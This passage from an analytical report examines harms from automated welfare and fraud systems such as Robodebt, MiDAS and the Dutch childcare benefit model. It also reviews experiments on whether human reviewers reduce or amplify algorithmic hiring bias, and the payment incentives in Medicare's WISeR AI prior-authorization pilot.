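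Researchers could repeat the test twice, once with a different model and once with the original model but better feedback, such as a database that recognises foreign universities. Comparing the results would show which change stops the gap from growing.

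## Benefit systems that acted without review

Welfare agencies let software decide cases long before anyone built language-model agents, and courts and official inquiries have since examined the results. In Australia and Michigan, systems with a simple model, or no trained model at all, seriously harmed particular kinds of people, and much of the damage came from the same arithmetic mistake.

### How Robodebt produced a false debt

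Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that ran from about July 2015 to November 2019 to recover welfare payments from people who had under-reported their earnings. Entitlement depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed only what each employer had paid over a longer period, often a full year. The software divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period, a method known as income averaging, and compared the result with what the person had reported.

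Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses her job and goes on benefits, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. Her total for the year is $13,000, so averaging assigns $500 to each of the 26 fortnights. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150, the system infers that each payment was too high by

0.5 × ($500 − $150) = $175.

That comes to a debt of $2,275 over 13 fortnights on benefits, although she owes nothing. The scheme could also add a 10% penalty, raising the bill to about $2,500.

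A man who earned $500 every fortnight would have the same annual income, and averaging would give his correct fortnightly earnings. The tax records are accurate for both people, so the error comes entirely from how her work was spread over the year. Under the same rules, someone who worked only three fortnights at $1,000 would have no false debt, because their average would stay below $150. The false debt is largest, at $2,348, for someone who worked 15 fortnights and claimed benefits for the other 11.

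Later steps depended on the debt being real. The government deducted money from current benefits, sent debt collectors and seized tax refunds. Most notices ordering the tax office or a bank to hand over money went out automatically, according to the inquiry extracts in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

### Who was exposed

Peter Whiteford analysed government data for the Royal Commission into the scheme and summarised his results on the website Austaxpolicy. Among benefit recipients with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income over the financial year, compared with around 5% of those on the main unemployment payment and between 5% and 10% of those on parenting payments. Of those whose income varied, more than 80% had periods when it was over $200 a fortnight above or below their average.

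Averaging was therefore wrong for nearly everyone who combined work and benefits. It was especially unsuitable for students, because the Australian tax year starts in July and the academic year starts around January. Deanna Amato, who brought a test case in 2019, had worked full-time for the first six months of the tax year and then claimed a student payment.

People could escape a false debt by proving what they had earned in each fortnight, up to five years earlier. The department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Letters went to old addresses and omitted the compliance team's telephone number because officials wanted people to respond online. These details come from the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of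 those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

The scheme thus disadvantaged people with irregular work, especially those who had moved house, lost their records or struggled with the website. None of these figures compares men with women or one ethnic group with another.

### The checks that disappeared

The department had compared tax and welfare records for years before Robodebt. Each year it picked about 20,000 files with large discrepancies and a strong likelihood of overpayment. An officer read each file and contacted the person. If that didn't explain the difference, the officer asked the employer for the dates on which the person had earned the money. The Parliament of Australia's *Data matching* also describes this step.

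Under Robodebt, a discrepancy became a debt unless the recipient could explain it. The department planned 866,857 reviews for the first three tax years, and by late 2016 it was sending 20,000 notices a week, equal to the number of reviews it had once done in a year.

The change is useful evidence because the department kept the basic comparison of records but altered what happened after a mismatch was found. A mismatch could do little harm by itself when officers investigated it. The effect of the change is hard to isolate, though, because the department also extended the process to files with smaller discrepancies and used averaging far more widely.

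The system made these decisions using fixed rules, not a trained model. CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* reports that the government had hoped to use AI, but a national research agency warned that the data might not be good enough. The Royal Commission called the rules "extremely rigid", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The system also had ordinary software faults that sometimes deleted income people had declared, or counted the same earnings twice because it failed to match an employer's name.

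### What the Royal Commission found

The commission concluded that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal", and that officials had received warnings from the start. In late 2014, government lawyers advised that income averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal ministers approved in 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change. The pilots implied that 60% of planned reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate, but managers judged success by the number of reviews completed and the money saved.

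Outside checks failed too. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government, investigated the scheme in 2017. Officials misled his office about the earlier legal advice, and he reported that the debts the system calculated were accurate given the information available. Ministers then cited his report to defend the scheme.

A tribunal set aside some individual debts, finding that averaging could not prove them. The department corrected those cases and kept using averaging for everyone else, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish these decisions. Appeals protected a few of the people who made them, but left averaging in place for people who didn't understand their debt notice or had already paid.

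The Robodebt scheme ended after the government's top legal adviser rejected income averaging in 2019. By then, the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). That Federal Court judgment approved a further $475 million in compensation.

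In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One intentionally misled colleagues while they were preparing the proposal for ministers, and the other intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The investigators cleared four other people, including a former minister.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

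The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency made a similar mistake that led it to accuse people of fraud. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to identify fraud and assess penalties. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports roughly 50,000 cases involving about 40,000 people. MiDAS decided more than 20,000 of the cases by itself, and staff had some involvement in around 28,000.

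By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of the cases with staff involvement and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%. In 72% of the reversals, it had averaged a person's wages over a quarter. If someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lost their job, averaging would assign them $500 in every week, including the eight weeks they were out of work. They would appear to have hidden a job while claiming benefits. In another 5%, the agency found that it had not overpaid the person.

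The reversal rate may overstate the error rate. After the US Department of Labor disallowed averaging, the agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers were often slow to do. Some of the reversed accusations may therefore have been correct.

The agency's director, Dale (2023), gave a higher figure, writing to the state's auditors that the system had a "93% error rate" in its fraud findings. This probably refers to the cases that the computer decided alone, which the agency had reviewed in 2016. If so, the cases with staff involvement were wrong about half as often, but they may have been different kinds of cases.

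FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported that innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars and that state auditors wanted the agency to explain its accusations better. In many of the cases reversed by 2017, the agency had collected none of the penalty. It owed refunds in 13% of the reversed cases. In 2022, the state spent $20 million to settle a class action over the system, which Bridge Michigan described as designed to run without human oversight.

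These reviews counted wrongful accusations but did not break them down by race, sex or age. They do show that the accusations depended on when people worked, because averaging would not have made someone who earned the same wage every week look guilty.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration wrongly treated parents who claimed childcare benefit as fraudsters and made some of them repay thousands of euros. A trained model, the officials' own searches and the rule for recovering money each played a part, and some of the unfair treatment had nothing to do with the model.

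*Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes the model used to score childcare benefit applications. The model learned from past examples of correct and incorrect applications and gave each new one a risk score between 0 and 1. It used several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare centre. Staff checked the highest-scoring applications by hand but could not see which indicators had produced a score. Being selected could delay a family's payment and lead to a demand for documents.

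From at least March 2016 to October 2018, one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was Dutch. Not being Dutch raised the risk score but could not by itself make it high. The model counted people with Dutch and another nationality as Dutch. It had no indicator for whether a foreign applicant was living in the country lawfully, which was what mattered for entitlement. The authority judged the use of nationality unnecessary and discriminatory.

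The administration dropped the indicator because it no longer helped to predict incorrect applications. Until then, a test of predictive accuracy alone would have supported keeping it. A fairness test comparing Dutch and non-Dutch applicants could have exposed the problem in the model, which is consistent with the model-centred view.

Officials also searched by nationality without using the model. In July 2013, officials requested a monthly list of applicants' nationalities to look for unusual activity in particular groups. In two fraud investigations, they obtained details of every applicant with a certain nationality. The authority found this use of nationality discriminatory too. It could not establish what came of the monthly searches because an employee had deleted the results. It later fined the tax administration €2.75 million. IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* emphasises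 the unlawful handling of dual nationality, which was in the administration's files but was not one of the model's indicators.

The administration read the law as all-or-nothing, so a parent who failed to account for part of the childcare costs could lose the entire benefit. Someone who had received €10,000 and lacked proof of a €500 payment might have to return all €10,000. A fairer model would have changed who came under scrutiny, but not the size of the repayment demands. The authority's findings also don't show how many of the parents who received these demands had been selected by the model.

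### Current cases in South Africa and Britain

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays 370 rand (about $23) a month to people with almost no other support. From April 2022, people could apply only online, and appeals were online too. The government often treated the result of an automated check as final. The software searched government databases and applicants' bank accounts for signs of income, and it could count any deposit as income, even a loan or money the applicant was holding for someone else.

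The number of recipients fell from 16 million when the grant began to 5.6 million in 2022, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). The grant's rules had also changed, so the drop does not show how many people were wrongly refused. In January 2025, the High Court ruled several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. It also found that online-only applications affected the right to equality. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal scheduled a hearing for 25 August 2026.

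In October 2026, a British member of parliament asked how many benefit claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation since 2023, how many of those referrals were upheld, and how the rates varied by protected characteristics such as race or disability. The welfare department replied that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" and gave none of the figures (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026).

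The word "directly" does not rule out a model that chooses claims for staff to review and possibly refer. The Dutch model worked roughly this way and was still discriminatory. In its answer, the department mentions staff reviews of claims "at risk of being incorrect" but does not explain how it identifies those claims. This omission is not evidence that the British reviews are biased. Checking for bias would require the department to publish selection and error rates for each group at every stage where software influences the choice.

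### What was in each model and what was outside it

Three of the five systems used fixed rules or database checks, so "model" here includes any formula that turns a person's records into a result.

| System | In the model or formula | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Income averaging and fixed rules for calculating debts | Burden of proof on recipients, removal of officers' checks, penalties, savings targets, concealed legal advice |
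| MiDAS | Automated fraud findings, many based on quarterly average wages | Penalties, limited staff involvement, poor explanations to claimants |
| Dutch childcare benefit | Risk score with an indicator for Dutch nationality | Officials' searches by nationality, staff not told why a case was selected, all-or-nothing recovery |
| South African grant | Bank and database checks that could treat any deposit as income | Online-only applications and appeals, results treated as final |
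| UK benefit reviews | Not disclosed; the department says no model refers claims directly for fraud investigation | Staff reviews, targets for savings |

The division between the model and the process around it is not always sharp. Under the broad version of the model-centred view, the choice to average income is a fault in the model, because its builders chose the formula. In Robodebt, replacing averaged income with actual fortnightly income would have removed the main error. But the tax office did not have fortnightly figures. The department used to get them from employers but had stopped to save staff time, so to repair the formula it would have had to restore that part of the process.

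### Would better testing have prevented the harm?

One objection is that these cases are weak evidence about AI, since they were failures of law and management. In RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, researcher Nataliya Ilyushina argued that "it is not the machine that failed", but people's judgment about what the machine could do. Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023) similarly argue in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* that the best protection is a strong culture of ethics and accountability in institutions.

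The Australian government could have tested its method on a few hundred past recipients whose payslips it had, by calculating their debts from average income and comparing the results with their real fortnightly earnings. So few people had stable incomes that the error would have been obvious. A similar test would have exposed the error in Michigan's quarterly averaging.

Officials in Australia had warnings about the Robodebt scheme from their lawyers and the pilot programs, and later from the tribunal, but nobody with the power to stop the scheme had a reason to do so. A better test would have prevented the harm only if a bad result had forced the department to stop. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear route for people to challenge automated decisions, published rules and algorithms that outside experts can check, and a body with the power to audit such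 systems for fairness and bias.

The objection is therefore mostly right about the causes, but it supports the system-centred view, because laws, managers and complaint handling are all part of the sociotechnical system. If they caused much of the harm, a fairness test of the model's outputs alone would have missed it. The Dutch case supports this conclusion less strongly, because the nationality indicator was a fault in the model that its developers could remove.

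### What carries over to agents

These cases show that automated systems can cause serious, systematic harm without sophisticated AI or biased weights. They can't show how often this happens, because inquiries investigate disasters and this section has no count of the automated benefit systems that worked well. They also can't show how much of an agent's bias comes from its model, since most of these systems had no model comparable to a language model.

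Agents might avoid some of these mistakes. Robodebt's fixed rules could not respond to anything outside their set fields, but an agent that read Amato's file could notice that she had started studying in the middle of the tax year and ask her employer for dates. Its operator would have to give it access to the file, a way to contact employers and instructions to resolve doubts before demanding money.

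Agents could be harder to correct than Robodebt, which applied one formula to everyone. Once the government accepted that averaging income was unlawful, it could identify and refund hundreds of thousands of people. An agent may give different reasons in each case, which would leave lawyers without a single rule to challenge and the agency without an easy way to find everyone affected. The agency would need to record the evidence and reasoning behind each decision.

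Robodebt's handling of missing replies is the part of the scheme most directly relevant to AI agents. It turned a missing reply into a debt, and an agent given the same instruction would do the same, however fair its model was. Before deploying an agent, a benefits agency could test the whole process with cases in which the letter never arrives, the employer has closed or the person cannot use the website. If those cases end in a debt without any evidence of what the person earned, the agency should change the instruction before the agent handles a real claim.

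## Whether human review removes bias

Robodebt did most of its damage after the department stopped having officers investigate each mismatch, so an obvious remedy for unfair automation is to restore human review. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as the default safeguard in new US public-sector policy. *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) reports that 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said in one survey that they don't reject applicants without human review.

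Supporters of human review expect reviewers to notice mistakes and to have information about the case that the model lacks. Critics answer that reviewers mostly go along with the model or add their own prejudices, and that review gives the public false assurance.

### How a reviewer can let bias through

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A recruiter with this tendency might approve a bad ranking or never look for a good candidate whom the agent left out. Experts can have this bias too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

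Reviewers can also follow a model's advice only when it matches their own preferences. Suppose a model recommends 40 of 100 applicants from each of two groups. A recruiter accepts all 80, then adds ten rejected applicants from group A but only two from group B. The employer interviews 50 people from A and 42 from B, an impact ratio of 0.84, although the model treated the groups alike. Correcting more of a model's errors for one group than for the other can widen a gap in the same way, even if both groups benefit.

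Whether human review removes bias also depends on how much time reviewers have. Ben Green, who studies public policy at the University of Michigan, points out that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). Clinicians who sign off on an insurer's denials in bulk have the same problem.

A reviewer may lack the information needed to recognise bias. If an agent selects 40% of one group and 28% of another, each rejection can still look reasonable by itself. There may also be no agreed right answer to check against. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that a reviewer in hiring has to consider discrimination law, which depends heavily on context, as well as the vendor's statistical definition of fairness. This makes it hard to establish whether the software has influenced the reviewer too much.

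### The Joint Research Centre experiment

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested how professionals respond to fair and discriminatory advice. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. For the hiring test, the applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. For the lending test, each applicant received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back.

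The researchers trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. They strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality, which reduced their accuracy from about 92% to 85%.

Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of the professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 used a fair model and 477 used a generic one. The researchers told the last two groups whether their model took gender and nationality into account. These groups also saw the model's grades for each applicant, both overall and on each characteristic it used. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done, so they had a reason to choose carefully.

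The recruiters mostly ignored the advice. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and they followed the fair models no more often than the generic ones. They also rated both kinds of model equally fair, despite the explanation. Ignoring the advice cost them money. Recruiters with the generic model hired people who completed 60 sums on average, but would have averaged 65 if they had followed its recommendations.

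Professionals without AI slightly favoured women. In a pair with one man and one woman who were otherwise alike, the woman had about a 54% chance of selection. This preference disappeared with the fair models. The generic models also pushed choices towards men, but the team describes the result differently in two publications. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a shorter paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a new bias against women. The detailed results in the full report describe a smaller bias against men overall, which became a bias against women among male professionals.

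The professionals tended to prefer applicants from their own country. The generic models made the professionals less likely to choose Italians. The fair models did not remove German professionals' preference for Germans, since a model that ignores nationality does not stop its user from considering it.

Gaudeul and colleagues' data only weakly support their conclusion that people followed the generic models more when the advice suited their own preferences. If people had accepted advice selectively, their stated preferences should have predicted their choices more strongly with a generic model than without one. Instead, preferences predicted choices about equally strongly in all three groups, as they would if the advice moved everyone by a similar amount.

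The team also interviewed 13 of the professionals, who saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer rules on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

### Screening résumés with biased advice

People followed advice much more closely in an experiment at the University of Washington. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 online participants choose three of five candidates to interview in each round. Two candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant chose him. Participants had four minutes per round. The first round had no AI advice, and the next three had simulated AI advice with different amounts of racial bias.

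Since participants chose three of the four qualified men, every shortlist had to include both men from one group and one from the other. The table shows the estimated probability that a shortlist included both White candidates, based on 1,526 rounds covering 16 occupations.

| AI advice | Higher-paid jobs | Lower-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favours White candidates | 75% | 70% |
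| Recommends only White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favours the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Recommends only the other group | 9% | 14% |

These percentages convert to impact ratios. If 90% of shortlists include both White candidates, each White candidate has a 95% chance of selection and each of the other two has a 55% chance, a ratio of 0.58. Under the moderate bias, the ratio for higher-paid jobs is 0.71. Without the software's advice, the ratio is about 1, so the people in this experiment chose fairly when the software did not influence them.

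When the AI recommended only non-White candidates for higher-paid jobs, even participants who called its recommendations poor shifted towards them.

The experiment probably exaggerates how much people defer in practice. The four main candidates were equally good by design, so following the AI was an easy way to break a tie. Most participants had little hiring experience, and a bad choice had no consequences for them. The "moderate" bias also came from the embedding models in Wilson and Caliskan's earlier audit, and later audits of other models found smaller racial differences, often in the opposite direction. But the results suggest that repairing a model can improve decisions that people nominally make themselves.

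### Recruiters on a Danish job site

Evidence from a working recruitment service is more favourable to human review. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) studied 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, software recommends 100 people from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters can check the list or skip it, then search for themselves. They typically contact about 20 people. The site hides candidates' names, photos and gender.

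Kaya and Bogers used the impact ratio to compare women's and men's chances of appearing on each list.

| Who chose the candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| AI alone (its top recommendations) | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who checked the list and could also search | 0.854 |
| *Of these:* chosen from the AI's list | 0.791 |
| *Of these:* found by searching afterwards | 0.876 |

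The combined process produced the most balanced lists. Recruiters improved on the AI's list when they chose from it, and even more when they searched beyond it.

The comparison between recruiters and software is fairly convincing because it holds when both are compared on the same vacancies. Where recruiters checked the AI's list, the ratio was 0.710 for the AI's top recommendations and 0.854 for the people the recruiters contacted. But these figures don't show how much of the remaining gap is unfair, because they count everyone in the database, including people unsuited to the job.

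The finding that recruiters do better with AI than without it is less certain. Recruiters decided when to check the list, partly based on the industry and how hard the vacancy seemed. The AI's own ratio was 0.710 for the vacancies they checked, which implies roughly 0.68 for the ones they skipped. The two groups of vacancies therefore differed by about 0.03 before any recruiter made a choice, while the gap between 0.813 and 0.854 is only about 0.04. Jobindex would need to assign vacancies at random to show that seeing the list helps.

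### Admissions officers and an arbitrary score

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized field experiment at a selective US university. The researchers built two similarly accurate models that scored applicants from 1 to 10. The models differed only in which years of past applications they were trained on, yet they gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, admissions officers saw the score from one of the two models, chosen at random.

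When the scores differed, showing the higher one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The effect was similarly small for first-generation students and for racial minorities underrepresented at the university. The officers seem to have treated the score as one input among many.

The estimate's margin of error is about 0.65 percentage points, so the true effect could be as large as 1.1 points. Only about 4% of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower score, so an effect that large would mean roughly a quarter more admissions. Lee and colleagues add that the university used the scores to help officers direct their attention, never as a cut-off, and that the results don't show that the models were fair. Both models learned from the university's past decisions. If both scored some group too low, switching between them would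 not reveal whether officers corrected for it.

In other field studies, human review reduced racial disparities in some cases and increased them in others. Lee and colleagues review research on child-welfare call screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which Black and White children were referred for investigation. The staff who screened the calls reduced that gap to 9%. In Kentucky, judges increased the disparity in bail decisions by overriding the recommended default in favour of harsher terms more often for Black defendants than for comparable White ones.

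### Why reviewers helped in some places

A simple model puts the two laboratory experiments on one scale. Suppose a reviewer copies the advice in a share *f* of cases and decides alone in the rest. If *A* is the rate at which the AI favours a group and *H* is the rate at which people favour it unaided, the final rate is

*fA* + (1 − *f*)*H*.

For higher-paid jobs in the Washington experiment, *H* was 0.49, *A* was 1 when the AI recommended only White candidates, and the final rate was 0.90, which gives an *f* of about 0.81. In the Joint Research Centre experiment, people with no view of their own would choose the better-graded applicant half the time. The professionals chose that applicant 55% of the time, which gives an *f* of at most about 0.10, because many of them would have preferred that applicant anyway.

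Under the formula, a low *f* protects applicants only when *H* is fairer than *A*, so less deference isn't always better. *H* was fairer at Jobindex, but in Kentucky the judges' own decisions increased the bias.

Reviewers could override the AI in every case, so that power can't explain the difference between these results. Whether the AI goes first also seems to matter little, since Jobindex recruiters saw the AI's list before searching and still found a more balanced set of candidates. Unlike the Washington participants, they could look beyond the AI's list.

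The time reviewers spend on each candidate may matter more. The Washington participants had less than a minute per résumé. Jobindex recruiters looked at an average of 106 CVs per vacancy, opened 24 and contacted 23, and their lists became more balanced at each stage. Kaya and Bogers suggest that closer attention made the choices fairer. However, recruiters also learned more about each candidate at each stage, and nobody varied how much time they had.

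Whether human review removes bias may depend most on what information reviewers have of their own. Admissions officers read recommendation letters that the models never received, while the Washington participants had to distinguish between four equally good candidates with little information besides the advice. This is an inference from comparing studies, since none of them varied how much information its reviewers had.

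Reviewers may also resist advice better if they commit to a view of the case first. None of the four main studies tests this. The Washington participants judged one round of candidates without advice, but they judged different candidates later with it.

### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Green (2021) argues that oversight rules can do harm even when reviewers try their best. He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He found that the evidence suggests people can't do what the policies ask, and that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable without fixing them. An agency can answer criticism by saying that a person makes the final decision, and both the agency and the vendor can blame that person when something goes wrong.

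Verfassungsblog (2025) makes a similar criticism of European law, warning that its rules on human involvement may provide only the appearance of oversight.

Green (2022) proposes reversing the burden of proof, so that an agency would have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that its planned human oversight works before using it. The public would then review the case through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. Under this rule, Robodebt's managers would have had to defend their plan in public before sending any debt notices.

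Still, people can do some of what these policies ask. The Jobindex recruiters and the Allegheny County staff reduced disparities, and Robodebt shows what can happen when an agency removes human checks. Review also has purposes besides catching errors. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, connects human oversight with accountability and empathy as well as non-discrimination. A person who has lost a benefit may reasonably want to explain their circumstances to someone who can act on them.

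This reply shows that review can be worth having, but it doesn't justify a rule that accepts any review as sufficient. Green's proposal would let an agency keep reviewers who demonstrably help. The evidence for the second flaw he identifies is weaker than for the first, because establishing it requires knowing what agencies would have done without the rules. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) cites research suggesting that human involvement makes people more willing to use AI while possibly reducing accuracy. That research fits Green's concern about false assurance, but it doesn't show that an oversight law caused any agency to adopt a bad system.

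### Which safeguards researchers have tested

Researchers have tested only a few ways to make review fairer, and the results are mixed:

| Safeguard | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove gender and nationality from the model | The Joint Research Centre found less gender bias, but German professionals still preferred Germans |
| Have reviewers take an implicit association test, which measures unconscious associations, first | Wilson and colleagues saw a shift of about 13% towards candidates who did not fit stereotypes, but no individual comparison was statistically significant |
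| Give reviewers a gender-balanced shortlist | An earlier experiment cited by Kaya and Bogers reduced bias in some occupations but not where reviewers had strong preferences |
| Explain the AI's recommendations | Earlier studies cited by Wilson and colleagues found that some explanations reduce over-reliance and others do not |

Warning reviewers doesn't belong in the table, because the Joint Research Centre warned everyone who used a generic model. Without an unwarned group for comparison, it is unclear whether the warning helped, but people still followed the generic models at least as much as the fair ones. Hiding names and photos doesn't belong there either, because Jobindex hid them throughout the study, which again left no comparison.

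Most official and academic advice concerns measures that these experiments did not test. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) gives employers a checklist that includes logging every override, feeding reviewers' disagreements into later versions and considering "frictional" designs, which make users stop and think. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training reviewers on cases where the AI is known to be wrong, and ensuring that overrides don't count against them when managers measure their speed. Gaudeul and colleagues want organisations to monitor final decisions for bias, set clear rules for overriding the AI and show reviewers how their past choices turned out.

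The strongest case is for monitoring final decisions, because it can reveal a skew from either the model or the reviewer. The employer should record the agent's recommendation, the reviewer's decision and the outcome for each group. If the impact ratio is 0.90 before review and 0.75 after it, the reviewers are adding to the disparity, and improving the model won't correct the part they add.

An employer could easily test the effect of asking recruiters to record their own choice before they see the agent's ranking, by requiring this for a random half of vacancies and comparing the shortlists. The extra step would take up some of the time that the employer bought the agent to save.

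## How payment and scarcity shape decisions

An insurer, like a hiring vendor paid for each post filled, can have a financial interest in how its software decides. If it keeps whatever it doesn't spend on treatment, it loses money on a wrongful approval and saves money on a wrongful denial. These interests lie outside the model, but they may determine which of the model's mistakes people fix. A system's errors could then mostly favour its operator, even if nobody intended that.

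The US government is running a large test of such an arrangement. Medicare, its health insurance for people with disabilities and people 65 or older, traditionally paid for most procedures without prior approval. In January 2026 it began a pilot called WISeR (the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. One private company in each state uses AI to review requests for more than a dozen procedures, including spinal injections, nerve stimulators and knee surgery for arthritis. The pilot could affect about 6.4 million people, according to *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026).

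### What the contractors are paid for

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, normally pays its regional contractors for the cost of reviewing claims (Hanson, 2026, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*). A WISeR contractor instead earns a share of the money Medicare does not spend.

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* sets out the calculation in words. A contractor earns a payment when it denies a request that fails Medicare's coverage rules and the denial stands. CMS starts with a benchmark *B*, the average amount Medicare spends on that service in the region. It then applies a discount *d*, a payment rate *r* and an adjustment *q* for the contractor's quality score. If the discount is a percentage taken off the benchmark, then

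payment = *B* × (1 − *d*) × *r* × *q*.

The document gives no percentages. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records of the pilot, says contractors can get up to 20% of the savings, according to Courthouse News. At that 20% rate, with a hypothetical 10% discount and a perfect quality score, a contractor would earn $900 (5,000 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 1) for denying a $5,000 procedure and nothing for approving it. Under the same assumptions, denying a $500 injection would earn $90, and denying a $20,000 implant would earn $3,600.

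Doctors can skip the request and treat the patient first. The contractor then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it, and the amount Medicare would have paid replaces the benchmark in the formula.

CMS has rules to discourage wrongful denials. A licensed clinician must review every denial. CMS audits the decisions, and inaccurate or late ones lower the quality score. A contractor gets only one payment per patient for a given service, however often the doctor resubmits the request, and loses that payment if a resubmission or an appeal succeeds. The contractor also bears the cost of reviewing each resubmission. CMS can also withhold payment or remove a contractor from the pilot.

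The contractors employ the clinicians, according to a CMS fact sheet, so the first safeguard relies on people whose employer gains from a denial. The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026) reports that EFF also questions whether the clinicians have enough time and authority to override the software. Those doubts matter because reviewers in other settings did better when they had time and information of their own.

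### What a wrongful denial is worth

The value of a wrongful denial to the contractor depends on how many people fight it. Let *P* be the payment, *h* the share of wrongful denials that someone challenges and *w* the share of those challenges that succeed. The expected payment is

*P*(1 − *hw*).

Medicare Advantage, the part of Medicare run by private insurers, offers a rough guide to *h* and *w*. In 2024, patients and doctors never appealed nine in ten denials there, and four in five appeals succeeded, according to the headline of an article that Terzo links to. With *P* at $900 and a success rate of 80%, the results are:

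| Share challenged | Share of wrongful denials that stand | Expected payment per denial |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | $828 |
| 50% | 60% | $540 |
| 100% | 20% | $180 |

Before counting costs, the contractor would earn more on average from wrongful denials than from approvals, even if every wrongful denial were challenged. When a denial is overturned, the contractor loses the payment and ends up with what an approval would have earned it. If clinicians' time and resubmissions make a denial $100 more expensive than an approval, wrongful denials remain more profitable than approvals until about 89% of them are overturned.

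EFF found in the released records that low quality scores reduce payments by only 5% to 10%, though the scores are supposed to add a real penalty. The cut applies to all of a contractor's payments, so it outweighs the earnings from a few wrongful denials but not from many. A contractor with 1,000 correct denials at $900 each earns $900,000. If it adds 121 wrongful ones, worth $828 each on average, it still earns slightly more than that after a 10% cut. Removal from the pilot would cost the contractor far more, so the strength of the deterrent depends on how many wrongful denials CMS's audits find and how the agency responds.

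Appeals also protect fewer people than the formula suggests. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, patients and doctors can appeal a denied claim, but a claim exists only after treatment. A patient who gives up on an injection because the contractor refused it in advance has no claim to appeal. If the clinic has enough staff for the paperwork, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician.

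### The first months of the pilot

Much of what the public knows comes from EFF's lawsuit. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) released about 1,000 pages of records in September, and *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) added more than 800 in October.

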